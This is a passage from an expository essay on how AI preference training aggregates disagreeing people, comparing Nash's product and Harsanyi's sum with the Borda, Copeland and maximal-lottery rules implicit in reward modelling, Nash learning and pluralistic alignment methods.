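A later result gives the product a wider role. With suitable exponents, every efficient outcome maximizes a weighted product. Let p₁ to pₙ be people's gains in some efficient outcome, all of them positive. When lotteries are available, some weighted sum is largest there. Call its weights a₁ to aₙ and its value T. Now give each person the exponent eᵢ = aᵢpᵢ/T, so that the exponents add up to 1. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so for any other attainable gains u₁ to uₙ,

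(u₁/p₁)^e₁ × … × (uₙ/pₙ)^eₙ ≤ e₁u₁/p₁ + … + eₙuₙ/pₙ = (a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ)/T ≤ 1.

The weighted product of the new gains is therefore no larger than that of the original gains. For example, Policy Y maximizes a weighted sum in which Cal counts twice as much as Ann or Ben. Everyone gains 0.6 from Y, so the exponents are 1/4 for Ann, 1/4 for Ben and 1/2 for Cal.

This doesn't favour the product over the sum, because the proof starts from a weighted sum that is largest at the same outcome. For any single decision, we can choose weights afterwards that make either rule select that outcome. The rules differ in how their choices change with the weights. As Cal's weight in the sum rises past 4/3, the sum's choice jumps from X to Y. If Ann and Ben each have an exponent of 1 and Cal's exponent rises from 0 to 4/3, the product's choice moves gradually from X to Y through every lottery between them. When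 Cal's exponent is 0.5, each policy has an even chance. A small error in the weights therefore matters less under the product, at least in this example.

### Independence and agreements made in advance

Most criticism of geometric rationality concerns independence. *On The Independence Axiom*, which defends giving up the axiom, discusses a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that if a group always carries out its plans, and at each stage ranks its options only by what can still happen, its preferences must satisfy independence.

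A group that reconsiders L after the coin lands doesn't carry out its plans, and a trader can exploit this. The trader charges a small fee to swap the group's S for L before the flip, and another to swap L back for S afterwards. The group has paid twice for the option it started with. It could protect itself by predicting that it will change its mind and refusing to pay for L. But then it keeps S, and both people expect 0.1 less than they would from L.

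The alternative is *resolute choice*, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in a 1990 book. The group chooses the best plan for the whole sequence of events and then sticks to it. If Ann wins the flip, Cal gets nothing, but the group still doesn't switch to S, because Cal had an equal chance of winning. Garrabrant gives a similar defence, that people should choose a policy in advance and honour it, including the parts that look unfair by the time they apply. In the earlier case where Ann gets 1 after heads, she should let Cal have the whole unit after tails, because she would have got it if the coin had landed heads.

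This shows that a group can violate independence without being exploited, but not that it should. After the flip, Cal has good reason to demand a new decision, and applying the product to the remaining options supports his demand.

The group also has to decide which past chances count. Garrabrant extends the idea to agreements that people would have made if they had thought about it earlier. Someone could then use Harsanyi's "great lottery of life" to object to the product, arguing that if people already had their fair chances before birth, nobody needs to share anything now. A defender of the product has to explain why the group should count yesterday's coin flip but not the lottery of birth.

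Other critics think the group could keep expected utility by describing outcomes in more detail. "Cal gets the unit when Ann would have got hers after heads" could count as a different outcome from "Cal gets the unit". A group that values the first more can give Cal the unit after tails and still maximize expected utility. As in Diamond's example, this works if people themselves care about the difference.

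It works less well for Nash's lottery between X and Y. Nash's product depends on the exact probability of each policy, so reproducing its ranking would require values that change with the probability. X would need a different value after a one-in-six chance than after an even chance. The expected-utility formula would then place no real limit on the group's preferences.

Some critics would accept the product as a procedure for settling disputes but deny that it represents a group's preferences. That seems a reasonable position for a developer, because people who disagree may want a procedure that gives each of them a share, even if no single rational person would choose the result.

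### An experiment comparing the two rules

*Intuitions of Compromise* reports an experiment on which rule matches people's judgements. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on proposals. In each question, they read about three proposals and their effects on three equal-sized groups, then chose the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives.

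For example, one proposal reduced the cost of a visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another reduced it by $51 for all three. The sum is higher for the unequal proposal (203 against 153), but the product is higher for the equal one (132,651 against 10,201).

Each of the four conditions had 102 participants. One group saw only the numbers. The other three also saw a bar chart, in which the sum's choice had the largest area, a three-dimensional chart, in which the product's choice had the largest volume, or both charts. The percentages are based on 216 answers per condition for questions where the rules disagreed and 132 for questions where they agreed.

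| Charts shown | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |

Support for the product was strongest among people who saw only the area chart, which was designed to illustrate the sum, so the charts probably didn't create the preference. But the people who saw no charts seem to have found the task hard. When the rules disagreed, they chose the proposal that neither rule recommended 29 per cent of the time. When the rules agreed, they chose the recommended proposal only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

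The participants were also unusual. All were adults in the United States who had completed at least 10,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Only 646 of the 3,239 people who took a screening test on reading charts passed it.

A larger problem is that the experiment added and multiplied dollars, days and years, whereas Harsanyi's theorem is about utilities. Someone who thinks the first $50 matters more than the next $50 can add utilities and still choose the equal proposal. If utility is the square root of the savings, the equal proposal has the higher total utility, about 21.4 compared with 21.1.

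The experiment also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product's choice whenever the two rules selected different compromises, but for two sizes of penalty the rules always selected the same one. The answers are strong evidence that people dislike very unequal compromises, but much weaker evidence that they judge compromises by the product.

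Which proposal has the higher product also depends on the zero point. If each group's gain over having no agreement were 100 larger under every proposal, the unequal proposal would have the higher product, at 4,080,501 compared with 3,442,951. The experiment didn't test whether people would change their answers in the same way.

The choice of rule may matter only occasionally in practice. When the study applied both rules to existing collections of moral judgements, they gave different answers in 1,521 of 98,694 cases in one collection and 89 of 12,600 in another. The study also tested language models, now obsolete, on the questions. GPT-4 usually favoured the product when the rules gave different answers, but when they gave the same answer, it often chose a different one.

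Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, report a less favourable result for Nash. They asked people about two scenarios. In one, more than 80 per cent thought that the outcome Malter and Metcalfe attribute to Nash's theory was immoral, and in the other a plurality did. However, the paper's argument refers to Nash equilibria as well as Nash's bargaining solution. Asking whether an outcome is moral also differs from asking whether it is the best compromise, because someone can think that a proposal is the best compromise available and still think it immoral that anyone had to compromise.

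## How preference training of language models aggregates disagreement

In standard preference training, developers collect only annotators' choices between pairs of answers. Harsanyi's sum and Nash's product both need utilities, so standard training uses neither rule.

Developers usually fit the reward model to these picks with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each answer a score and assumes that the scores determine how often people pick one answer over another. If answers y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), the chance that someone picks y is

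σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give y an even chance of being picked over z, a lead of 1 gives it a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Each pick of y over z adds −log σ(r(y) − r(z)) to the *loss*, which measures how badly the scores predict the picks. This amount is close to zero if y has a large lead, and it grows as y falls further behind. The developer looks for the scores with the smallest total loss.

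Those scores describe one person. If two thirds of annotators prefer policy X (answer freely) to Y (answer within limits), the model treats them as a single person who prefers X and picks Y by mistake a third of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical" user. (In their analysis, the same is true of direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model.)

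### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Suppose the developer has unlimited data, compares every pair of answers equally often, and can give each answer any score. At the best-fitting scores, a tiny change to r(y) makes no difference to the loss. Differentiating the loss turns this into an equation for each answer y:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z),

where P(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y to z and both sums run over all the other answers z. The right side, divided by the number of other answers, is y's Borda score, the average share of people who prefer y to another answer. The left side, divided by the same number, is the average that the scores predict. The fitted model therefore gets every answer's average right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

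If we add 1/2 to both sides, as if each answer also tied with itself, the left side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)) and the sum is over all answers z. The function f is the same for every answer and increases with t, so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rate players in tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan and colleagues, applied the result to language models.

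For Ann, Ben and Cal, X has a Borda score of 2/3, Y has 1/2 and Z (decline to answer) has 1/3. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.47, 0 and −0.47. They predict that people pick X over Y 61.5 per cent of the time and X over Z 71.8 per cent of the time. The true share is 66.7 per cent in both cases, and the two errors cancel out.

In the last stage of training, the developer trains the language model to favour high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In theory, this multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*b*·*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and *b* is larger when the penalty is weaker, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the model started with an even chance of each policy, X gets about 50 per cent when *b* is 1 and 99 per cent when *b* is 10, so strong optimization can turn a two-to-one preference into near certainty.

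The Borda rule doesn't always choose the compromise, although Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable answers and mention the criticism that it rewards bland ones. Here Y is the compromise, but X wins because two people rank it first, even though it is Cal's least favourite.

Cal can improve his position by falsely saying he likes Y best, which raises Y's Borda score to 2/3, level with X. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this kind of gain gives annotators in general an incentive to misreport their preferences.

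### Majority labels and Nash learning

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue gets 6 and green gets 2, so standard training favours red even though most people like blue best.

The result changes if the developer cleans the data first. Many developers, according to Halpern and colleagues, take a majority vote on each pair and keep only the winner, treating the minority's picks as noise. Every P(y, z) is then 1 or 0, and an answer's Borda score becomes the share of head-to-head contests that it wins. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is the *Copeland rule*. Blue beats both red and green by three to two, so it comes first. (A small penalty on large scores is needed here, because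 the score of an answer that wins every contest would otherwise grow without limit.)

A step that looks like routine data cleaning therefore replaces one voting rule with another. Collecting only one label for each pair has a similar effect, because that label is automatically the majority of those collected. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that, with one evaluator per comparison, training respects majorities and elects Condorcet winners. But a single label can misrepresent the wider group. If one of Ann, Ben and Cal is picked at random to compare X with Y, there is a one-in-three chance that Cal is picked and the data show a clear win for Y.

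The Copeland rule also produces many ties. In the earlier majority cycle among Ann, Ben and Cal, each policy wins one contest, so they all tie. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) suggests choosing at random in such cases, with probabilities taken from a two-player game.

*Nash learning from human feedback* is built on this game. The developer trains a model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Unlike a list of scores, such a model can represent a cycle. The developer then looks for a *policy* in the technical sense, a probability for each possible answer, that does as well as possible against whichever rival policy does best against it:

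max over π of min over π′ of P(π, π′),

where P(π, π′) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. If there are finitely many answers and no penalty for drifting from the original model, the solution is a maximal lottery. In practice the developer approximates it by self-play, training the language model against opponents generated from its own earlier versions.

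| Training method | Voting rule | Colours | Cycle among X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores fitted to individual picks | Borda | Red | Three-way tie |
| Scores fitted to majority labels | Copeland | Blue | Three-way tie |
| Nash learning | Maximal lotteries | Blue | 1/3 each |

With only two answers, all three methods follow the majority, as we would expect from May's theorem. With more than two, a developer can defend the choice of method by citing the uniqueness theorems for the Borda rule and for maximal lotteries, but those theorems start from different axioms.

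Nash learning tolerates some errors in the preference model. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the predicted shares with other payoffs and ask when a Condorcet winner is still certain to be chosen. If no pair is exactly tied, it is enough for the payoffs to show correctly which answer wins each contest, even if they get the size of each majority badly wrong.

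For the same reason, the method does little for minorities. With Ann, Ben and Cal's original preferences, X beats both other policies, so Nash learning chooses X every time and Cal never gets an answer he prefers. Changing the payoff may not fix this, because Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee in general that the model gives each answer with a chosen frequency that reflects how many people favour it.

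### Near-copies of an answer

The Borda rule's sensitivity to near-copies is a bigger problem in training than in most elections. An election usually has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a developer typically samples answers from a language model, which may phrase the same answer in many ways.

Suppose the training data include two clumsier paraphrases of policy Y, which everyone likes slightly less than Y. X still beats every other answer by two to one, so its Borda score stays at 2/3. Y gets 1/3 against X, 2/3 against Z and 1 against each paraphrase, for an average of 3/4. Y now leads X, although nobody has changed their mind about X, Y or Z.

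Copies of an option can also lower the original's ranking. Suppose the five people's colours now include three more shades of red, so similar to the first that everyone picks between them at random. Ties with these copies lower red's Borda score from 0.7 to 0.58. Blue stays at 0.6 and takes the lead.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard loss has this weakness and propose a weighted version. Their method treats all possible answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together. Each answer in the data gets a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The method then multiplies the loss from each comparison by the weights of both answers. If red, blue and green each cover a third of the space, the four shades of red have a combined weight of one third. The weighted average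 is then 0.63 for red and 0.57 for blue (counting an answer's comparison with itself as a tie), the same as without the copies.

The guarantee depends on people being almost evenly split between nearly identical answers. That is plausible if they choose at random when they barely see a difference, but everyone consistently ranks the paraphrases of Y below the original. If X, Y and Z each cover a third of the space and Y shares its third with the paraphrases, the weighted averages for X and Y are both 11/18, so the weighting removes Y's lead but leaves the two tied.

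Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on answers that language models had written to a single prompt, with language models as annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard rewards much more than the weighted ones. But the weights depend on which similarity measure the developer chooses. Two answers that differ by one "not" may be close under one measure and far apart under another.

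Other voting rules don't remove the problem entirely. With majority labels, X still beats Y and the two paraphrases. In the cycle, however, adding the same paraphrases breaks the three-way tie, leaving X and Y with three wins each and Z with one. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. For example, suppose 50.1 per cent of people prefer X to Y and X beats everything else. If a better-worded Y wins over another 0.2 per cent, it beats X. If it also beats every other answer, all the lottery's probability moves from X to the new version.

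### Answers that everyone prefers

The Borda rule satisfies the Pareto condition, but real reward models can violate it because training can't set each answer's score independently. A neural network computes every score with the same parameters, so changing one answer's score changes others too.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Ge and colleagues, studies *linear* rewards, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. It proves that under the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of others, the best-fitting weights can reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

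Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* how this can happen with a single annotator. To put numbers on their example, suppose each answer has two features, and the annotator values it at half the first plus the second. Answer A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01), so they are worth 0.5, 0 and 0.005. The annotator therefore prefers A to C and C to B.

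Suppose the squares of the reward's two weights must sum to 1. Weights of 0.45 and 0.89 match the annotator's priorities, but they put A only 0.45 ahead of B. Weights close to 1 and 0 put A about 1 ahead of both B and C, which predicts two of the three comparisons much better. They give C a reward of about −0.01, which is below B's. In the third comparison, B and C are so similar that the loss is about the same whichever ranks higher.

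Developers don't usually fix the size of the weights like this, but disagreement among annotators limits it in much the same way. If some annotators prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, a large gap between the two scores in either direction predicts some annotators' choices badly, so the best-fitting gaps stay moderate. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget that goes mostly to comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features. A unanimous preference between two similar answers may get almost none of it.

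The failure can still occur with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree. In their construction, two thirds of the annotators disagree with the other third about every pair of answers except one, and the two answers in that pair are almost identical. They arrange the other answers so that only one polynomial fits the disputed comparisons perfectly, and that polynomial wrongly ranks the pair everyone agrees on. Eight answers are enough to produce the failure with polynomials of degree two. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and conjecture that it extends to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

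These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common, and the answers whose order is reversed are nearly the same. A reversal would matter more if the voters were principles instead of people. Hollender and Kraiczy are thinking of methods such as Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the comparisons. With principles as voters, the reward could favour an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

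One remedy is to change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards satisfy the Pareto condition if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all involve differences of the same size. A developer can make the sizes equal by rescaling, but covering every direction may require collecting new comparisons. Even when the data meet both conditions, the reward can contradict majority preferences.

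Ge and colleagues replace the loss instead. Their rule builds a ranking from the top down. For each place, it tries the remaining answers in order of their Copeland scores and accepts the first one that some linear reward can rank there without reversing a unanimous preference. They assume that each annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward, which is hard to check.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that assumption and add a separate correction to each answer's score. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in that order or the reverse. If the feature's weight is 1, adding 1.001 to the middle answer's score puts it first. Their program finds the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference and every majority preference, except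 for a few majority preferences that it drops to break cycles.

A correction for one answer is no use for scoring a new one, so the developer would deploy only the linear part. A second version of the program therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on data in which groups of five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. They used 500 questions at a time and counted how often the linear part reversed a majority or unanimous preference:

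| Method | All reversals | Reversals of unanimous preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss | 17.51% | 2.24% |
| Program with corrections | 1.39% | 0.44% |

The overall rate fell by 16.12 percentage points, or about nine tenths. However, the test used the same comparisons that the program used to find the weights, so it doesn't show how well the reward ranks new answers. A defender of the Borda rule wouldn't count every reversed majority as an error, since putting red above blue reverses a majority. The smaller fall in reversed unanimous preferences is harder to dispute.

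### Strength of preference

Even a perfect reward model would lack information that both Harsanyi's and Nash's theorems need. Suppose Cal values Y at 0.9 instead of 0.6. He still ranks the policies Z, Y, X, so everyone's rankings are unchanged and X still wins under the Borda rule. But the sum of utilities now favours Y, by 2.1 to 2.

If people sometimes pick the answer they like less, how often they do so reveals something about the strength of their preferences. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people are more consistent when they care more, so Cal would pick Y over X more often if he valued Y at 0.9. With enough repeated answers from Cal alone, a developer could work out how much more he values Y than X, but standard training hides this difference by pooling everyone's picks.

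For example, suppose utility is measured so that a gap of 1 between two answers gives a person a 73 per cent chance of picking the better one. Answer X is better than answer Y by 1 for Ann and for Ben, and worse by 3.23 for Cal. Ann and Ben each pick X 73 per cent of the time and Cal picks it 4 per cent of the time, so X gets half of all picks. It would also get half if all three were indifferent. No amount of pooled data can distinguish these two cases, even though Y is better by 1.23 in total in the first and neither answer is better in the second. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, even with two annotators and two answers, every method can be wrong about the average reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

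Gölz and colleagues measure how much harm this can do. They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume a person picks the better of two answers with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in utility between the answers and β describes how consistent people are. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average the method achieves, for the group where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half the best possible average utility.

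If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. When β is 5, the exact bound is about 2.5, so for any method there is some group whose members get, on average, no more than about 40 per cent of the best they could have had. These are the bounds for large β:

| Method | Without a limit on drift from the original model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Between about β and a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β, and sometimes unlimited |
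| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Nash learning therefore has the best guarantee possible when each person gives one comparison. Reward-model training does worse, especially when the developer limits how far the model can drift. Only the highest-scoring answer matters without a limit, but under a limit the gaps between scores also affect each answer's probability, so errors in the size of those gaps can make the result worse.

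The guarantees are better when people make random mistakes. When everyone always picks the answer they prefer, a faint preference and a strong one produce the same data, and the distortion of even the best randomized voting rules grows at least with the square root of the number of options. With random mistakes, the distortion doesn't depend on that number. An example that Gölz and colleagues take from earlier work shows why. If each person votes for an option with a probability equal to their utility for it, the number of votes estimates the total utility. The Bradley–Terry formula is curved, which makes its estimate only approximate and causes the remaining distortion.

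These are worst cases, and a typical group may lose much less. The analysis also assumes that β is the same for everyone, which builds in an interpersonal comparison. A careful annotator who always picks the same answer looks like someone with a lot at stake. If Cal is tired or distracted, he will look almost indifferent, and his loss from X will seem smaller than it is.

Developers could learn more by asking each person for more than one comparison. Suppose half the people pick X and half pick Y. With one pick per person, developers can't tell whether everyone is indifferent or two equal camps feel strongly. If they ask each person twice, indifferent people will give the same answer about half the time, whereas members of the two camps will almost always repeat themselves. Halpern and colleagues report results by two research groups showing that, under some conditions on how preferences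 vary, two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then use that distribution to maximise the sum of utilities, the Nash product or something else.

Collecting more comparisons from each person helps only if the method keeps track of who made them. Gölz and colleagues show that the β/2 limit still applies to the Borda rule and to maximal lotteries when each person makes two or more comparisons, so the extra data won't improve the worst case for standard training or Nash learning.

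Another option is to show people three answers and ask which is best. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, under suitable assumptions, this also reveals almost everything about how preferences vary.

Collecting response times might take even less effort from annotators. People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so the time a pick takes helps show how strong the preference is, which the pick alone doesn't. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a standard psychological model of decision-making to estimate a group's average preference from picks and times, without knowing who made which pick. The usual training datasets don't record times, though recording them would take little extra equipment. Developers would still have to separate deciding time from reading time, since otherwise long answers would make strong preferences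 look weak.

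## Ways to build AI for people who disagree

Standard preference training applies a voting rule that few developers chose on purpose. The alternatives differ mainly in when they combine people's preferences. Some researchers write down a rule and train one model to follow it. Others train several models and choose between them when someone asks a question. Still others ask the public to agree on principles before training starts.

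### Combining rewards by a formula

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, fit a separate reward model to each person's picks. (The models share most of their structure, because one person rarely supplies enough comparisons to train a whole model.) If N people's models give an answer the rewards r₁ to r_N, the group's reward for it is

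(1/α) × log[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N].

The developer chooses α. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α falls below 0, people with low rewards count for more, until only the lowest reward matters.

Park and colleagues derive this family from six axioms. An answer is better if it gives someone a higher reward and nobody a lower one. Everyone counts equally, and small changes in rewards never change the group's ranking abruptly. People who get the same reward from two answers don't affect how the group ranks them. Moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, and adding the same amount to everyone's rewards doesn't change the ranking.

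Park and colleagues allow α to be positive, but it shouldn't be. A positive α gives the most weight to whoever is best off, which violates the axiom about moving reward to the worse-off. The last axiom should also require that everyone receive the same amount. As they word it, each person could receive a different amount, and then only the plain average would satisfy all the axioms.

The second detail matters for Ann, Ben and Cal. Policy X (answer freely) wins if α is above about −0.57, and Y (answer within limits) wins if α is lower. When α is −1, Y wins, but if we add 1 to Cal's rewards for every policy, X wins instead, because Cal now looks well off whichever policy is chosen. Under Harsanyi's sum, this change would not affect which policy wins. To use the formula with a negative α, a developer has to compare how well off people are, as well as how much they gain or lose.

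Such a developer also gives up Harsanyi's Pareto condition for lotteries. In the earlier example, Ann and Cal both prefer a coin flip to getting 0.4 each. But with α set to −1, the flip scores 0.38 however it lands, below the 0.4 for the sure option, so the group rejects it.

Changing the last axiom gives a different family of rules. If multiplying everybody's rewards by the same number must not change the result, the group either adds up powers of people's rewards or multiplies the rewards together. If the result must also stay the same when each person's rewards are multiplied by a different number, as in Nash's scale invariance, only the product qualifies. This derivation doesn't use contraction independence, but someone still has to set each person's zero point.

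Whether a method adds or multiplies preferences also depends on what people report. Park and colleagues consider asking each person to give every answer a probability instead of picking one. Suppose Ann gives X 80 per cent and Y 20 per cent, while Cal gives X 10 per cent and Y 90 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, averaging their rewards amounts to multiplying their probabilities for each answer, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to total 100 per cent. The square roots are about 0.28 for X and 0.42 for Y, so X gets 40 per cent after rescaling.

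### Ranking everything the system could do

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids comparing the sizes of people's rewards. For a given option, it calculates the share of all the system's possible options, including every lottery, that each person likes less.

We can picture the lotteries over X, Y and Z (decline to answer) as a triangle with one policy at each corner. For each of Ann, Ben and Cal, 60 per cent of the triangle's area is worse than Y, and changing the zero or unit of anyone's utility wouldn't affect that figure.

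One rule for using these percentages picks the option whose lowest percentage is highest, which is Y. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some option always beats at least 1/e of the possibilities, about 37 per cent, for every person. Another rule, a version of the Borda rule, adds up each option's percentages and picks X, which totals 200 against 180 for Y.

A third approach gives every group of people a veto in proportion to its size, so 40 per cent of the people can block 40 per cent of the possibilities. Cal can then block the third of the triangle that he likes least, and Ann and Ben together can block two thirds. The surviving options are lotteries between X and Y that give X a chance of roughly 9 to 25 per cent. They include Nash's lottery, which gives X a one-in-six chance.

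All of these rules satisfy Nash's scale invariance, but they give up contraction independence. Suppose we restore the policy W, which is worth −1 to Ann and Ben and 0.5 to Cal. All three like it less than Y. Ann and Ben now prefer Y to 92 per cent of the lotteries, but Cal prefers it to only 68 per cent. To raise the lowest percentage, the first rule switches from Y to a lottery with a 19 per cent chance of Z. Cal's utility rises from 0.6 to 0.68, and Ann's and Ben's fall to 0.48. The method no longer needs an exchange rate between people, but it needs an agreed list of everything the system could do.

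Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and a random factor multiplied each person's losses. On the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well, adding up rewards scored 0.44 and the rule that raises the lowest percentage scored 0.02. But the test treats the factors as meaningless. If the factors had reflected how much each person stood to lose, favouring the people with large ones would have been easier to defend.

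### Influence in proportion to numbers

When 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer another, standard training and Nash learning both end up giving the first answer every time, unless training limits how far the model can move from its starting point. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model instead give the two answers 51 and 49 per cent of the time. Its main axiom requires each answer's probability to be at least some fraction of the share of people who like that answer best.

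This keeps May's anonymity and neutrality but gives up positive responsiveness, since an option that leads no longer wins outright. It also rules out always choosing the Condorcet winner, because if some people like another option best, that option must get some of the probability.

Drawing one person at random and adopting their favourite would satisfy the axiom perfectly. For Ann, Ben and Cal, that gives X two thirds of the time and Z one third. But the usual training data contain only comparisons between pairs, and the number of people who rank each policy first can't be worked out from those. Three people with the rankings YXZ, XYZ and ZXY would produce exactly the same comparisons as Ann, Ben and Cal, but each has a different favourite.

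Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on the share of people who like each answer best. If only a third of people prefer Y to X, at most a third can like Y best. They find the lowest such limit for each answer and make the probabilities proportional to these limits. The limits are 2/3 for X, 1/3 for Y and 1/3 for Z, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

The method limits what a group can gain by lying. Cal can raise Z's probability from 1/4 to 1/3 by claiming to prefer X to Y. But Y's probability then falls to zero, and Cal's expected utility drops from 0.40 to 0.33.

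A bigger drawback is that the proportional lottery can leave everyone worse off than another lottery would. It gives Ann and Ben 0.65 each and Cal 0.40, while Nash's lottery gives them 0.67, 0.67 and 0.50, so all three would prefer Nash's. Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies a Pareto condition, but that condition applies to single answers, not lotteries. The measure of proportionality is based only on people's first choices, so a compromise that is everyone's second choice does not count towards it.

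A developer can trade proportionality against majority support by adjusting one parameter. The settings range from the proportional lottery to Minimax, the rule that Holliday and Pacuit's theorem singles out for three options. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the proportional method's pick to a random film 60 per cent of the time, and every film got at least 49 per cent of its proportional share. At the Minimax end, people preferred the pick 78 per cent of the time, but the lowest share any film got fell to zero.

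Taking turns works well for choosing films, because someone who dislikes tonight's choice may enjoy tomorrow's. It helps Cal much less if unrestricted answers would lead strangers to his home, because they need to get the address only once.

### Several models instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small collection of reward models, each with a weight, and fine-tune a separate language model on each. They call the collection *calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the reward models that score the first higher have a combined weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. For Ann, Ben and Cal, two reward models are enough. One has weight 2/3 and ranks the policies in the order X, Y, Z, and the other has weight 1/3 and ranks them in the order Z, Y, X.

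The system can then show answers from all the models, let each user pick a model, or draw one at random for each question. These three options correspond to the three kinds of pluralistic AI.

Calibration doesn't determine what the system does, though. The three imaginary people with different favourites also form a calibrated collection for the same data. If the system draws a model at random, it picks X two thirds of the time and never picks Y with the first collection, but picks each policy a third of the time with the second. Halpern and colleagues accept that nobody can recover people's actual rankings from such data, and aim only for some collection that fits the data.

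They also want to leave out extreme reward models, and prove that doing so reduces accuracy only a little. They measure how extreme a model is by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator. Ann's ranking disagrees a third of the time and Cal's two thirds of the time. If 99 people shared Ann's ranking and only Cal had the reverse, the figures would be 1 per cent and 99 per cent. The measure shows how unusual a view is, so a harmless minority taste can score as badly as a wish to hurt people. Anyone who removes models by this score uses the majority's views to decide which minorities the system will serve.

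Personalization goes further and gives each person their own model. This works well when an answer affects only the person who reads it. If Ann wants blunt film reviews and Cal wants gentle ones, both can have what they want. Data are a practical limit, since each model can learn only from one person's picks. Park and colleagues suggest sorting people into clusters and training one model for each cluster. Using fewer clusters gives each model more data, but more people who disagree then share a model. Fitting one reward to all of them combines their preferences in the usual way.

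A more basic limit is that many answers affect people who didn't ask for them. Giving Cal a discreet model doesn't protect him, because the strangers use their own. To protect him, the developer has to choose information that no user's model will reveal, including Ann's. Ann, Ben and Cal then have to choose one policy for everyone again. The same happens when many people read a single answer, such as the minutes of a meeting or a moderation decision on a forum.

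Offering a slate of answers postpones the problem only while the slate has room for every group's answer. Suppose five groups, with 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent of the users, each want a different answer, and the slate has three places. Giving the places to the three largest groups leaves 15 per cent of users without the answer they want. If the smallest group has the most to lose, perhaps it should have a place, but then one of the three largest groups must give up its own. Deciding whether to make that change requires an interpersonal comparison of what the two groups stand to lose.

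### Agreeing on principles

People who disagree about particular answers may still agree on general principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,002 American adults, who proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers cut the 1,127 submitted statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and rules that training couldn't put into effect, such as one that the AI should report crimes.

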